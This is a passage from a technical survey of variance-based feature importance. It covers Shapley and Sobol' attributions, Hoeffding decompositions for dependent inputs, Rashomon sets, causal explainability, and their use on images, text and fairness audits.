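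All the refitted measures assume that the learner comes close to the best possible model for each set of inputs. With too few records or an unsuitable learner, a low score may mean only that the learner failed to find the relationship.

### Measuring dependence without a predictive model

*Model independent feature attributions* (Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, 2021) scores sets of inputs without training a model. Each set's score is the statistical dependence between those inputs and the outcome, usually measured by distance correlation. This measure compares the distances between records' inputs with the distances between their outcomes, and it is zero only if the inputs and the outcome are independent. The Shapley value then divides the total dependence among the inputs.

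They tested the measure on 10,000 records in which the outcome was whether two fair coins differed. Each coin alone had a distance correlation of 0 with the outcome but a Shapley value of 0.265. XGBoost, a method that builds many decision trees in sequence, predicted the outcome perfectly, yet its built-in importance score assigned all the importance to one coin. The two Shapley values sum to only 0.53, although the coins completely determine the outcome, because distance correlation reaches 1 only for linear relationships. This makes the values harder to interpret than shares of variance. Distances also depend on the inputs' units, but a variant of the measure corrects for this.

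The method needs only a column of numbers to explain, so an analyst can apply it in turn to outcomes, predictions and residuals. In one simulation, Fryer and colleagues fitted a linear model to data from

$$y=x_1+x_2+5x_3x_4x_5+\varepsilon,$$

where $x_4$ and $x_5$ are coin flips that switch the effect of $x_3$ on or off. The predictions depended significantly more on $x_3$ than the outcomes did, and less on $x_4$ and $x_5$. All three had positive shares in the residuals. When the researchers added the product $x_3x_4x_5$ to the model, these differences disappeared.

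Another simulation tracked a model with 50 inputs as the data changed after training. Over ten periods, the true coefficient of $x_3$ rose from 1 to 2 and that of $x_4$ fell from 1 to 0. With 1,000 records per period, their shares in the outcome moved in the same directions, and the residuals showed $x_3$ as the larger source of the new errors. SAGE values, computed on a version with only four active inputs, also rose for $x_3$. The model's coefficient for $x_3$ was increasingly wrong, but the rise in SAGE could be misread as the model making better use of that input.

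These are simple cases with known answers. Fryer and colleagues describe the diagnostics as proofs of concept.

### Importance across all good models

An alternative to refitting with fewer inputs is to examine every model that predicts nearly as well as the best one. Researchers call these models the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. In 2019, Aaron Fisher, Cynthia Rudin and Francesca Dominici proposed reporting the range of an input's importance across the set.

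Recent algorithms can list many such models. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) ranks inputs by how much worse the collection of good trees becomes when each input is removed. It compares the ranking from the single best tree with the ranking from at least 10,000 trees, using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. For the single best tree, $\tau$ was 0.71 on a diabetes dataset, 0.02 on a steel annealing dataset and −0.22 on a bank customer dataset. For the best 100 trees, it was 0.89, 0.59 and 0.64. A ranking from one tree can evidently be worthless as a description of the data, and using 100 trees removes much of the problem.

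*From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) does the same for linear models that can use at most ten of 1,000 inputs. In simulated data with strong correlations, some of the 1,000 best models used input 599 and others used input 600 instead. The two inputs had similar importance, but an analyst with a single model would have seen only one of them.

These ranges still leave out inputs that nobody measured. Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, widen them to allow for this. If an unmeasured input divides people into groups, each group has its own correct model of the measured inputs. The analyst states how inaccurate any of these models could be when applied to everyone, and includes all models up to that level of error. The interval for an input's importance is then

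$$\Bigl[\min_f \Phi_j(f)-\tau_j-\alpha,\ \ \max_f \Phi_j(f)+\tau_j+\alpha\Bigr],$$

where $\Phi_j(f)$ is the importance of input $j$ to model $f$ in the records, $\alpha$ allows for the limited sample, and $\tau_j$ allows for importance differing between the groups. The permitted level of error also includes a margin for the sample's size.

Donnelly and colleagues tested the intervals on four real datasets, including COMPAS, with outcomes generated from two decision trees. A hidden variable determined which tree applied. The intervals contained the true importance in more than the intended 80% of cases, at sample sizes from 100 to 500,000. Leaving out any of the corrections could make them fail. The test was favourable because the researchers supplied the true values for the hidden variable's effects, which a real analyst has to guess. They also measured importance by permutation, so Hooker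 and Mentch's objection still applies to each model's score.

Donnelly and colleagues then studied which inputs predict whether borrowers repay, using data from FICO, a credit-scoring company. The strongest input was an external risk score that banks often pay for. Every model with an error rate close to the best, 29%, depended on it. When they allowed error rates of up to 32%, to account for unmeasured inputs such as income, at least one model didn't depend on the score at all. They conclude that more interpretable inputs could easily replace it. The result shows only that these data can't rule that out, and a bank would have to collect the unmeasured inputs to find out.

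## Decomposing functions of dependent inputs, 2007 to 2026

Refitting shows which inputs help predict an outcome. An analyst who wants to explain one fitted model has to choose between interventional values, which rely on synthetic inputs, and conditional values, which can credit an input the model doesn't use. Hoeffding's decomposition avoids both problems, but only because it assumes independent inputs. Since 2007, statisticians have tried to extend it to dependent inputs in a way that uses the real joint distribution and gives no credit to unused inputs.

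### A weaker form of orthogonality

For $f(x)=x_1$ in the ten records, Hoeffding's formula gave $x_2$ a main effect. The formula uses the expected prediction given $x_2$, which changes with $x_2$ here because the two inputs are dependent.

In 2007 Giles Hooker, building on work that Charles Stone published in 1994, defined the terms by a condition instead of a formula. They must add up to $f$, and each must average to zero when only some of its own inputs are known:

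$$f(x)=\sum_S f_S(x_S),\qquad E[f_S(X_S)\mid X_R]=0\ \text{ for every } R\subsetneq S.$$

The interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$, for example, must average to zero at every value of $x_1$ and at every value of $x_2$, so it contains nothing that either input could explain alone. Statisticians call this hierarchical orthogonality. Each term is uncorrelated with the terms for smaller subsets of its inputs, but the main effects of different inputs may be correlated. If the inputs are independent, all the terms are uncorrelated and the result is Hoeffding's original decomposition.

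For $f(x)=x_1$, the constant 0.5 and the main effect $x_1-0.5$ meet the condition and leave nothing for $x_2$. An analyst can rely on this answer only if no other terms meet the condition as well. Hooker's result assumed that the inputs fill a box, with a probability density that stays between two positive limits. Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, prove that the terms exist and are unique under a weaker condition. There must be some constant $M>0$ such that, for every set $S$,

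$$p(x)\ \geq\ M\,p_S(x_S)\,p_{-S}(x_{-S}).$$

The left side is the density of the case $x$. The product $p_S\,p_{-S}$ is the density $x$ would have if the inputs in $S$ were independent of the rest. Under this condition, dependence can make a case rarer, but only by a limited factor. In the ten records, each mismatched pair has a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.25, so $M=0.4$ works. If values can occur separately but not together, their combination has a density of zero, so no $M$ works.

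Correlated Gaussian inputs also violate the condition, although they can take every combination of values. With a correlation of 0.6, the density where one input is two standard deviations above its mean and the other is two below is about 0.3% of what it would be under independence. Further out in the same direction, the ratio approaches zero. Chastaing and colleagues avoid this in their experiments by mixing correlated Gaussian inputs with independent ones. Recent work on continuous inputs, including *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) and *Explaining Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Causal Forests and the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2026), has returned to the stricter assumption that the inputs lie in a box and have a bounded density.

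For two inputs, Chastaing and colleagues compute the main effects alternately. The analyst subtracts the current estimate of one effect from $f$, averages what remains at each value of the other input, then swaps the inputs and repeats. The centred inputs are $u_1=x_1-0.5$ and $u_2=x_2-0.5$. The table starts from the main effect of $x_2$ that Hoeffding's formula produced for $f(x)=x_1$.

| Round | Effect of $x_1$ | Effect of $x_2$ |
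|---|---|---|
| Start | – | $0.600\,u_2$ |
| 1 | $0.640\,u_1$ | $0.216\,u_2$ |
| 2 | $0.870\,u_1$ | $0.078\,u_2$ |
| Limit | $u_1$ | 0 |

The mistaken credit for $x_2$ shrinks to 36% of its previous size each round, but it would not shrink at all if $x_2$ were an exact copy of $x_1$.

### Oblique projection

Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, explain the decomposition geometrically. Each centred function of the inputs can be drawn as an arrow whose length is its standard deviation. The correlation between two functions is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. In the ten records, $u_1$ and $u_2$ have a correlation of 0.6, so their arrows meet at about 53 degrees.

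A conditional expectation is an orthogonal projection, which finds the nearest point on an axis. The $x_1$ and $x_2$ axes meet at about 53 degrees, so the point on the $x_2$ axis nearest to $u_1$ is $0.6\,u_2$, which gives $x_2$ its closed index of 0.36. An oblique projection onto the $x_2$ axis instead moves parallel to the $x_1$ axis. Since $f(x)=x_1$ lies on the $x_1$ axis, this movement reaches the $x_2$ axis at the origin, and the projection is zero.

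### Conditions for a unique answer

A decomposition of this kind is unique only if the spaces of functions its terms come from are linearly independent. Il Idrissi and colleagues make two assumptions that guarantee this independence for functions of any number of inputs.

- Non-perfect functional dependence: two sets of inputs share no information beyond what is in the inputs they have in common. No set can therefore determine an input outside it. The assumption also rules out two measurements that always have the same sign, because a function of that sign could belong to either.
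- Non-degenerate stochastic dependence: for every pair of sets, find the largest correlation between a function of one set and a function of the other, after removing whatever is a function of both. Put these numbers, with minus signs, in a matrix that has a row and a column for every set and ones on the diagonal. The matrix must be positive definite, which means that all its eigenvalues are positive.

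In the ten records, the only nonzero off-diagonal entries are the two that pair $x_1$ with $x_2$, and both are −0.6. The smallest eigenvalue is 0.4, so both assumptions hold.

The proof builds the possible terms in order of how many inputs they involve. It starts with the constants, then takes the functions of each single input that average to zero. For each pair, it takes the functions of the two inputs that are uncorrelated with everything so far, and it continues in this way to larger sets. The assumptions ensure that any function of the inputs in a set splits into a sum of terms for smaller sets and a remainder orthogonal to them all, which is the new term.

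To prove uniqueness, Il Idrissi and colleagues expand the square of a sum of terms. The cross products can reduce it by no more than the correlations in the matrix allow, so

$$E\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_S f_S(X_S)\Bigr)^2\Bigr]\ \geq\ \lambda\sum_S E\bigl[f_S(X_S)^2\bigr],$$

where $\lambda$ is the matrix's smallest eigenvalue. If $f$ had two decompositions, the differences between their terms would add up to zero. The left side would then be zero, and because $\lambda>0$, every difference would be zero too.

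Every term involving an unused input is therefore zero. If $f$ depends only on the inputs in $S$, the construction for $S$ already decomposes it into terms for subsets of $S$, and this decomposition is unique. Two models that agree on every combination of input values that can occur also have identical terms, because the calculation uses only those combinations.

These two properties conflicted in the dispute over correlated inputs, where $f(x)=x_1$ and $g(x)=x_2$ agreed on all eight matched records. The theorem does not resolve that conflict, because it excludes cases where each input determines the other. When all ten records are included, only the two mismatched ones distinguish $f$ from $g$. If one input is a near-copy of another in real data, the division of credit between them will likewise depend on a few unusual cases, where the model's predictions may be least reliable.

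The assumptions allow some distributions that the density condition excludes. Any two Gaussian inputs qualify unless their correlation is 1 or −1. Owen and Prieur's example, in which only $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ can occur, also qualifies. If these three points are equally likely, the correlation is −0.5, and every function of the inputs is a constant plus a multiple of each input, with no interaction.

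The matrix condition becomes harder to satisfy as inputs are added, although Il Idrissi and colleagues call their conditions very mild. With three inputs, it already fails if every pair has a correlation of 0.5. The decomposition may still exist in such cases, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. In *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, Bénard (2025) writes out such a decomposition for a function of six Gaussian inputs with the same pairwise correlations.

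### Structural and correlative contributions

Because some terms are correlated, the variance of $f$ includes their covariances as well as their variances. Il Idrissi and colleagues define two quantities for each set $S$:

$$\text{structural: } \operatorname{var}(f_S(X_S)),\qquad \text{correlative: } \sum_{R}\operatorname{cov}(f_S(X_S),f_R(X_R)),$$

where $R$ runs over the sets that neither contain $S$ nor lie inside it. Together, all the contributions add up to the variance of $f$. Chastaing and colleagues had already defined a sensitivity index as the sum of the two parts for a set, divided by the total variance.

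For $f(x)=x_1$ in the ten records, $x_1$ has a structural contribution of 0.25, which is the whole variance. The term for $x_2$ is zero, so both of its contributions are zero, even though the analyst used the real distribution.

Now suppose that the model approves an applicant only if both inputs are 1, so $f(x)=x_1x_2$. In terms of the centred inputs,

$$x_1x_2=\bigl(u_1+\tfrac12\bigr)\bigl(u_2+\tfrac12\bigr)=0.4+\tfrac12u_1+\tfrac12u_2+(u_1u_2-0.15).$$

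The average of $u_1u_2$ is 0.15. Moving this amount from the interaction to the constant brings the constant to 0.4, the average prediction. The interaction meets the condition because the bracket averages zero at each value of $x_1$ and each value of $x_2$. When $x_1=1$, $u_1=0.5$ and $u_2$ averages 0.3, so $u_1u_2$ averages 0.15 and the bracket averages zero. When $x_1=0$, both signs reverse and the average product stays the same. The same argument applies to $x_2$ by symmetry.

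Each centred input has variance 0.25, and their covariance is 0.15. Each main effect therefore has variance $0.25\times0.25=0.0625$, and the covariance between the main effects is $0.25\times0.15=0.0375$. The product $u_1u_2$ is 0.25 in eight records and −0.25 in two, so its variance is $0.5^2\times0.8\times0.2=0.04$.

| Term | Structural | Correlative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.0625 | 0.0375 | 0.10 |
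| $x_2$ | 0.0625 | 0.0375 | 0.10 |
| Interaction | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| All | 0.165 | 0.075 | 0.24 |

The model approves 40% of cases, so its variance is $0.4\times0.6=0.24$, as it should be.

Chastaing and colleagues tested their estimates on $f(x)=x_1+x_2+x_1x_2$ with two correlated inputs, using 50 simulated datasets of 1,000 records. The true indices were 0.39 for each input, of which 0.14 was correlative, and 0.22 for the interaction. Their estimates averaged 0.42, 0.41 and 0.17. Estimates based on the classical formulas averaged 0.64, 0.65 and 0.41, which add up to 1.7.

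An input's correlative contribution can be negative, and so can its total. For $f(x)=2x_1-x_2$ in the ten records, $x_2$ has a structural contribution of 0.25 and a correlative one of −0.30, for a total of −0.05 out of an output variance of 0.65. Its effect partly offsets that of $x_1$ because the two inputs tend to be high together. The small total does not mean that the model makes little use of $x_2$, so an analyst should report the two parts separately. *Generalized Sobol sensitivity indices for dependent variables* (2013) warns that conclusions can depend on how the analyst splits the index.

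### The dependence effect

An auditor concerned about redlining will also want to know what they can infer about the predictions from an input the model doesn't use. Il Idrissi and colleagues define the dependence effect of each set of inputs as the variance of the difference between the oblique and orthogonal projections of $f$. For $f(x)=x_1$, the two projections onto the $x_1$ axis are identical, so $x_1$ has no dependence effect. On the $x_2$ axis, the oblique projection is zero and the orthogonal one is $0.6\,u_2$, so $x_2$ has a dependence effect of $0.36\times0.25=0.09$.

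If $x_2$ is race, its structural contribution of zero means the model does not use race. Its dependence effect of 0.09, or 36% of the variance, means the predictions still differ by race. Shapley effects combine these two facts into a single figure, 18%.

The dependence effect is harder to interpret for an input that the model uses. For $f(x)=x_1x_2$, it is 0.0225 for each input, but this is not a share of the variance, which is 0.24. A model can also have no dependence effects even when its inputs are dependent. For example, the model $u_1u_2-0.15$, which consists only of an interaction, has none in the ten records. Il Idrissi and colleagues state that the effects all vanish only under independence, which is true when they vanish for every function, not just for one.

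To measure interaction separately from dependence, they also calculate Sobol' indices as if the inputs were independent and scale them to the real variance. For $f(x)=x_1x_2$, this assigns 0.08 to each input and 0.08 to the interaction. The calculation draws each input separately, so it again evaluates the function on synthetic inputs.

### Choices that remain

Il Idrissi and colleagues note that their terms are unique only because they choose an orthogonal remainder at each step. If an analyst instead requires every interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$ to be a multiple of $x_1x_2$, every function of the two inputs still has exactly one decomposition, and $x_2$ is still assigned none of the variance when $f(x)=x_1$. But $f(x)=x_1x_2$ becomes a pure interaction, which accounts for the entire variance of 0.24. The zero for unused inputs therefore depends less on this choice than the split between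 main effects and interactions does.

Mara (2025), in *Hoeffding HDMR, Sobol’ HDMR and the Shapley Value*, describes another approach, which converts the inputs into independent ones before decomposing $f$. The analyst keeps the first input unchanged, then takes only the part of each later input that the earlier ones leave undetermined. The results depend on the order of the inputs. For $f(x)=x_1$ in the ten records, $x_2$ gets none of the variance if it comes second but 36% if it comes first.

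The decomposition of a function of $d$ inputs also has $2^d$ terms, and no general formula for them exists when the inputs are dependent. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) still calls computing them "a difficult and open problem". Researchers have made the most progress with tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees, and with yes-or-no inputs.

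### Tree ensembles

A decision tree returns the same prediction for every case in a leaf, so the terms of its decomposition can be step functions. Bénard's algorithm, TreeHFD, divides the inputs into a grid at the values where the tree splits them, so each term needs only one number per cell. TreeHFD chooses these numbers by least squares so that the terms reproduce the tree's predictions on the available records and come as close as possible to hierarchical orthogonality. It repeats this for every tree and adds the results. By default, it includes only main effects and pairwise interactions.

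Bénard tested it on six Gaussian inputs, every pair of which had a correlation of 0.5, and an outcome equal to

$$\sin(2\pi x_1)+x_1x_2+x_3x_4$$

plus noise. The exact decomposition gives nothing to $x_5$ and $x_6$, while conditional values credit both. The total error of TreeHFD's terms fell from 1.94 with 100 records to 0.14 with 10,000. The error of terms computed by TreeSHAP stayed at about 1.2 from 1,000 records onwards. This comparison favours TreeHFD, because TreeSHAP was not designed to estimate these terms. More surprisingly, TreeSHAP's terms were closer overall to this decomposition than to the exact interventional or conditional ones.

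On nine real datasets, main effects and pairwise interactions accounted for 97% to 99.9% of the variance of the fitted models. For California house prices, TreeHFD's main effect for longitude had a clear peak at the San Francisco Bay Area. TreeSHAP largely missed the peak because it mixed the effect of longitude with the interaction between longitude and latitude. That interaction accounted for 16% of the variance under TreeSHAP and 4% under TreeHFD.

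TreeHFD needs no synthetic inputs, but it needs access to the trees, which proprietary software may not provide. It is also slow on deep trees unless the analyst prunes them.

### Yes-or-no inputs

Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2025), in *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, found an explicit formula for models whose inputs are all 0 or 1. Each term is a number $\beta_S$ multiplied by a fixed function,

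$$\psi_S(x)=\frac{(-1)^{\sum_{i\in S}x_i}}{2^{|S|}\,p_S(x_S)},$$

where $p_S(x_S)$ is the probability of the values in $S$. The numerator changes sign whenever one input in $S$ changes. In an average over that input, each value's probability cancels the probability in the denominator, which leaves a plus and a minus of equal size. Every $\psi_S$ therefore meets the condition for hierarchical orthogonality, whatever the distribution, provided that every combination can occur.

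In the ten records, $\psi_{12}$ is $1/(4\times0.4)=0.625$ for matched pairs and $-1/(4\times0.1)=-2.5$ for mismatched ones. For $f(x)=x_1x_2$, the coefficients are

$$x_1x_2=0.4-0.25\,\psi_1-0.25\,\psi_2+0.16\,\psi_{12},$$

which gives the same terms as before. With more inputs, the analyst finds the coefficients by least squares from recorded predictions, without running $f$ again. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) extends the explicit approach to inputs with more than two values.

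Ferrere and colleagues avoid computing $2^d$ coefficients by keeping only the terms for single inputs, or for single inputs and pairs. They tested this on tree ensembles and neural networks trained on six datasets. The last two columns show how much of each model's variance these terms reproduced.

| Dataset | Inputs | Records | Terms kept | Tree ensemble | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
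| Entacmaea protein | 13 | 8,192 | up to pairs | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Chess endgames | 35 | 3,196 | single inputs | 0.90 | – |
| Graphics-chip running times | 40 | 241,600 | up to pairs | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| GB1 protein | 80 | 149,361 | up to pairs | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Mushrooms | 116 | 8,124 | single inputs | 1.00 | – |
| Green fluorescent protein | 233 | 54,025 | single inputs | 0.97 | 0.72 |

Each calculation took about two minutes or less on a laptop and provides explanations for every record. For the GB1 protein, though, the terms leave out a third of the models' behavior. The 0.97 for the green fluorescent protein is less impressive than it looks, because that tree ensemble was not very accurate and had probably learned only simple effects.

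The experiments provide little evidence of how well the method handles dependence. The Entacmaea data contain all $2^{13}=8{,}192$ combinations once each, so the inputs are independent and the older theory would have been enough. In the other five datasets, most combinations never occur and the decomposition is not unique. Ferrere and colleagues select one decomposition by adding a penalty on large coefficients, which they call a heuristic.

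In the eight matched records, $\psi_1$ and $\psi_2$ are identical, so $f(x)=x_1$ fits equally well with a coefficient of −0.5 on either one or −0.25 on both. A penalty on squared coefficients selects the equal split, which gives the unused input half the credit. Ferrere and colleagues acknowledge that no agreed principle yet identifies the best decomposition when combinations are missing.

They also found that their method and TreeSHAP gave similar scores to the ten most important inputs on all six datasets. This suggests that switching between the methods would rarely change which inputs an analyst reports as most important. It can't show that either method is right, because the correct answers aren't known.

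### Using a causal graph instead

The oblique decomposition treats dependence between inputs as a property of the population, whatever its cause. Gao and Zhao (2024) argue in *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance* that the cause matters. For example, if one video on a platform is an unauthorised copy of another, the two are identical as inputs, but the original creator deserves all the credit.

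Their measure comes from studies of twins, which compare people with different genes and the same environment. Applied to a model with independent inputs, the comparison gives Jansen's formula for the total Sobol' index. For dependent inputs, the analyst first draws a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each variable then has its own source of randomness, independent of the others, which covers whatever its causes do not determine. The explainability of a set $S$ is

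$$\xi_S=\frac{\operatorname{var}(Y-Y'_S)}{2\operatorname{var}(Y)},$$

where $Y'_S$ is the outcome after redrawing the randomness of the variables in $S$ and letting the changes pass along the arrows. These values can't be negative, and neither can the shares for interactions derived from them.

The results depend on the graph, even when the data are the same. Gao and Zhao take two variables, $w_1$ and $w_2$, that are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and an outcome $Y=w_1w_2$. In all three versions below, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are statistically independent, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are separate coin flips with values −1 and 1.

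| Causal assumption | Explained by $w_1$ | Explained by $w_2$ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither affects the other | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $w_1$ affects $w_2$, with $w_2=w_1e_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $w_2$ affects $w_1$, with $w_1=w_2e_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, $Y=w_1\times w_1e_2=e_2$, so only the randomness of $w_2$ affects the outcome.

Even the right graph may not determine the explainability of an input. Suppose that in the ten records race, $x_2$, affects neighbourhood, $x_1$, and that the model is again $f(x)=x_1$. In these records, $x_1=1$ for 80% of people with $x_2=1$ and for 20% of people with $x_2=0$. Perhaps 60% of people would live in a different neighbourhood if their race were different, and the other 40% would not. The explainability of race is then 0.6. But the records are equally consistent with everyone living in a different neighbourhood if their race were different,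 where $x_1$ would always equal $x_2$ for 80% of people and always be the opposite of $x_2$ for the other 20%. The explainability of race would then be 1. No dataset can distinguish these two cases, because nobody observes the same person with two different races.

Gao and Zhao assume comonotonicity, which here means that nobody's neighbourhood would change in the opposite direction. This assumption gives a single answer, 0.6. They applied the measure to real income data under the same assumption and found that sex and education explained a substantial part of income inequality, in a pattern that varied with age.

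The measure also partly addresses the objection that attributions depend on which inputs the analyst lists. Adding variables to the graph does not change the total explainability of a set that includes all of its members' causes, as long as the analyst also adds any newly listed causes to the set. In this example, the oblique decomposition assigns race zero because the model does not use it, while counterfactual explainability assigns race at least 0.6 because race affects an input that the model does use.

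## Use on images, text and decisions about people, 2021 to 2026

To measure the influence of inputs in a photograph or a film review, the analyst must first decide what counts as one input and what it means to remove it. A table of loan applicants already separates its inputs into columns, but a photograph has thousands of pixels that mean little individually.

### Fading parts of a photograph

Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, apply the total Sobol' index to image classifiers. They divide a photograph into a grid of 11 by 11 squares, which gives 121 inputs, and make many masked copies of it. In each copy, every square gets its own random number $m$ between 0 and 1, and its pixels change from their original brightness $p$ to

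$$p'=m\,p+(1-m)\,b,$$

where $b$ is a baseline brightness, such as 0 for black. The square is untouched if $m=1$ and blank if $m=0$. The analyst runs the classifier on every copy and records its score for one class, such as "lynx". A square's total index is the share of the variance in these scores that involves that square, alone or together with others.

Jansen's formula requires pairs of masks that differ in only one square. Fel and colleagues draw two sets of 32 masks, then make 32 more for each square by copying that square's numbers from the second set into the first. This takes $32\times123=3{,}936$ runs per photograph.

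A simpler method, occlusion, blanks out one square of the image at a time. It has the flaw that Štrumbelj and Kononenko showed with "1 OR 1". If a classifier recognises a face whenever at least one eye is visible, occlusion gives each eye a score of zero. If masks instead hide each eye independently half of the time, each eye alone explains a third of the variance and their interaction explains the last third, so each eye has a total index of 2/3.

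A total index doesn't show whether a square raised or lowered the score, so Fel and colleagues offer a signed version that takes its sign from occlusion.

The analyst draws the masks independently, so the inputs are independent and Hoeffding's decomposition applies exactly. But every index describes a population of faded copies of one photograph, which the classifier would not receive in practice. The indices also depend on the choice of baseline. A square that is already black can't change when it fades to black, so it gets zero influence even if the classifier relies on its darkness. In *Position Paper*, which treats the whole field of machine learning interpretation as a form of sensitivity analysis, Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) share the concern that a model's outputs for synthetic inputs may reflect nothing in the real world.

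### What the image benchmarks measured

Fel and colleagues used two main tests. In the pointing game, a method succeeds if its highest-scoring pixel falls inside the box a person drew around the object. In the deletion test, the analyst turns pixels grey, starting with the ones ranked most important, and tracks the classifier's score. A lower result is better because it means the score fell sooner. The table gives results for two closely related networks, ResNet50 for the pointing game (on the Pascal VOC dataset) and ResNet50V2 for deletion. RISE is an earlier method that also uses random masks. Grad-CAM and integrated gradients need access to the network's internals.

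| Method | Needs internals? | Pointing game | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total Sobol' index | no | 89.6% | 0.121 |
| RISE | no | 86.4% | 0.127 |
| Occlusion | no | – | 0.350 |
| Grad-CAM | yes | 90.4% | 0.141 |
| Integrated gradients | yes | – | 0.123 |
| Always the centre, or random order | – | 69.6% | 0.235 |

The Sobol' method took about 6 seconds per image, half as long as RISE, while Grad-CAM took 0.015 seconds. On the three other networks in the deletion test, the Sobol' method again did better than RISE but did worse than integrated gradients. First-order indices, which ignore interactions, scored 0.170 on ResNet50V2, so ignoring interactions would remove about two fifths of the method's advantage over a random order.

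These 2021 results come from networks that were already several years old, although *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) still presents the method for large vision models. Each test still provides the same kind of evidence. The pointing game measures whether an explanation points to where people say the object is. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a correct explanation should point to the water and would therefore fail the test. Fel and colleagues make the same criticism and add that the game is no use when the prediction is wrong, which is often when someone wants an explanation.

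The deletion test comes closer to testing faithfulness to $f$, because it checks the explanation against the classifier's own scores. But it uses photographs with grey patches, which resemble the masked copies used to compute the Sobol' indices more than they resemble real photographs, so, like the loan test, it is not a neutral comparison.

### Removing words

Because a word, unlike a pixel, cannot be partly faded, Fel and colleagues kept a word if its mask number was above 0.5 and deleted it otherwise, so a typical mask removed half of the words. They explained the outputs of two classifiers that judge whether a film review is positive. To score the explanations, they deleted up to 20 words from each of 1,000 sentences in order of claimed importance. Lower scores are again better.

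| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.531 | 0.440 |
| Signed Sobol' index | 0.598 | 0.461 |
| Total Sobol' index | 0.662 | 0.523 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.689 | 0.538 |

Occlusion, the worst method on images, was the best on reviews. Fel and colleagues explain that deleting half of a review often removes the words that support the decision. When they changed the masks to delete far fewer words, the Sobol' score for BERT, a neural network for text, improved to 0.527, about level with occlusion. The masks define the population over which the Sobol' index measures variance, so changing how many words they delete changes the quantity the index measures.

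### Decomposing a language model's output

A deletion order gives each word one number, which can hide how words jointly affect the output. *SPEX* (2025) looks directly for these joint effects among inputs, which can be words, whole documents or image patches. To remove a word, the analyst replaces it with a marker for missing text. The output $f(m)$ is then a function of the mask $m$, where $m_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is visible and 0 if not.

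*SPEX* uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". The scores below are invented to illustrate the method. They represent a language model's rating of how positive the sentence is when one or both of two words are masked.

| "never" | "fails" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| visible | visible | 0.9 |
| masked | visible | 0.1 |
| visible | masked | 0.5 |
| masked | masked | 0.5 |

A Fourier transform writes such a function as a sum of parity terms, each of which changes sign whenever one of its words appears or disappears. The coefficient for a set of words $K$ is

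$$F(K)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_m(-1)^{\sum_{i\in K}m_i}f(m),$$

where $n$ is the number of words and the sum runs over all $2^n$ masks. With "never" as word 1 and "fails" as word 2, the result is

$$f(m)=0.5-0.2\,(-1)^{m_1}+0.2\,(-1)^{m_1+m_2}.$$

If every mask is equally likely, these are the terms of Hoeffding's decomposition, and Ferrere and colleagues' formula for yes-or-no inputs reduces to the same functions. Each squared coefficient is a component of the variance. Here "never" alone accounts for half of the variance, and its interaction with "fails" accounts for the other half.

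"Fails" has no term of its own, and its Shapley value is zero. Revealing it lowers the score by 0.4 if "never" is hidden and raises it by 0.4 if "never" is visible, so the two effects cancel. Yet masking "fails" in the full sentence lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.5. A list of one number per word cannot show that the effect of "fails" depends on whether "never" is visible.

A passage of 100 words has $2^{100}$ coefficients, too many to estimate individually. *SPEX* relies on two properties that earlier theory and its own experiments support. The functions are sparse, meaning that most coefficients are close to zero, and of low degree, meaning that the large coefficients involve few words. If no term involves more than two of the 100 words, only 5,051 coefficients remain. Sparse Fourier methods reduce the work further by searching for the few large coefficients instead of estimating each one.

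To test faithfulness, an analyst can use the retained terms to predict the model's output for new masks. If the new masks are also equally likely, the share of variance lost is the sum of the squared omitted coefficients divided by the total variance. In the example, the best explanation without interactions would reproduce only half of the variance. This is a fair test of whether the terms describe $f$ on masked text. It doesn't test the choice of marker, and a language model may respond to a sentence with gaps by trying to fill them in.

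*ProxySPEX* (2025), which also looks for sparse interactions, distinguishes which combinations of inputs matter from how a model computes with them. Researchers study the computation by tracing circuits inside the network. An influence measure can help them decide where to look, but it can't replace circuit tracing.

### Detecting unequal treatment

Models used for decisions about people take ordinary tables of inputs, so the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values arises again. Auditors usually compare groups rather than single cases. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) proposes a stricter criterion than demographic parity, called equal treatment, which requires the whole list of Shapley values, and not only the predictions, to have the same distribution in every group.

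A model can satisfy demographic parity without equal treatment because effects can cancel. Suppose a hiring model adds a test score and an interview score. One group does well on the test and badly in the interview, and the other does the reverse by the same amounts. The predictions have the same distribution in both groups, but the Shapley values do not. Equal treatment does guarantee demographic parity, because each prediction is the sum of its Shapley values plus a constant.

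Mougan and colleagues test the criterion with an Equal Treatment Inspector, a classifier trained to predict each person's group from the model's Shapley values. They split the records into three parts. They train the model on the first part and the inspector on the model's Shapley values for the second. On the third, they measure the inspector's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

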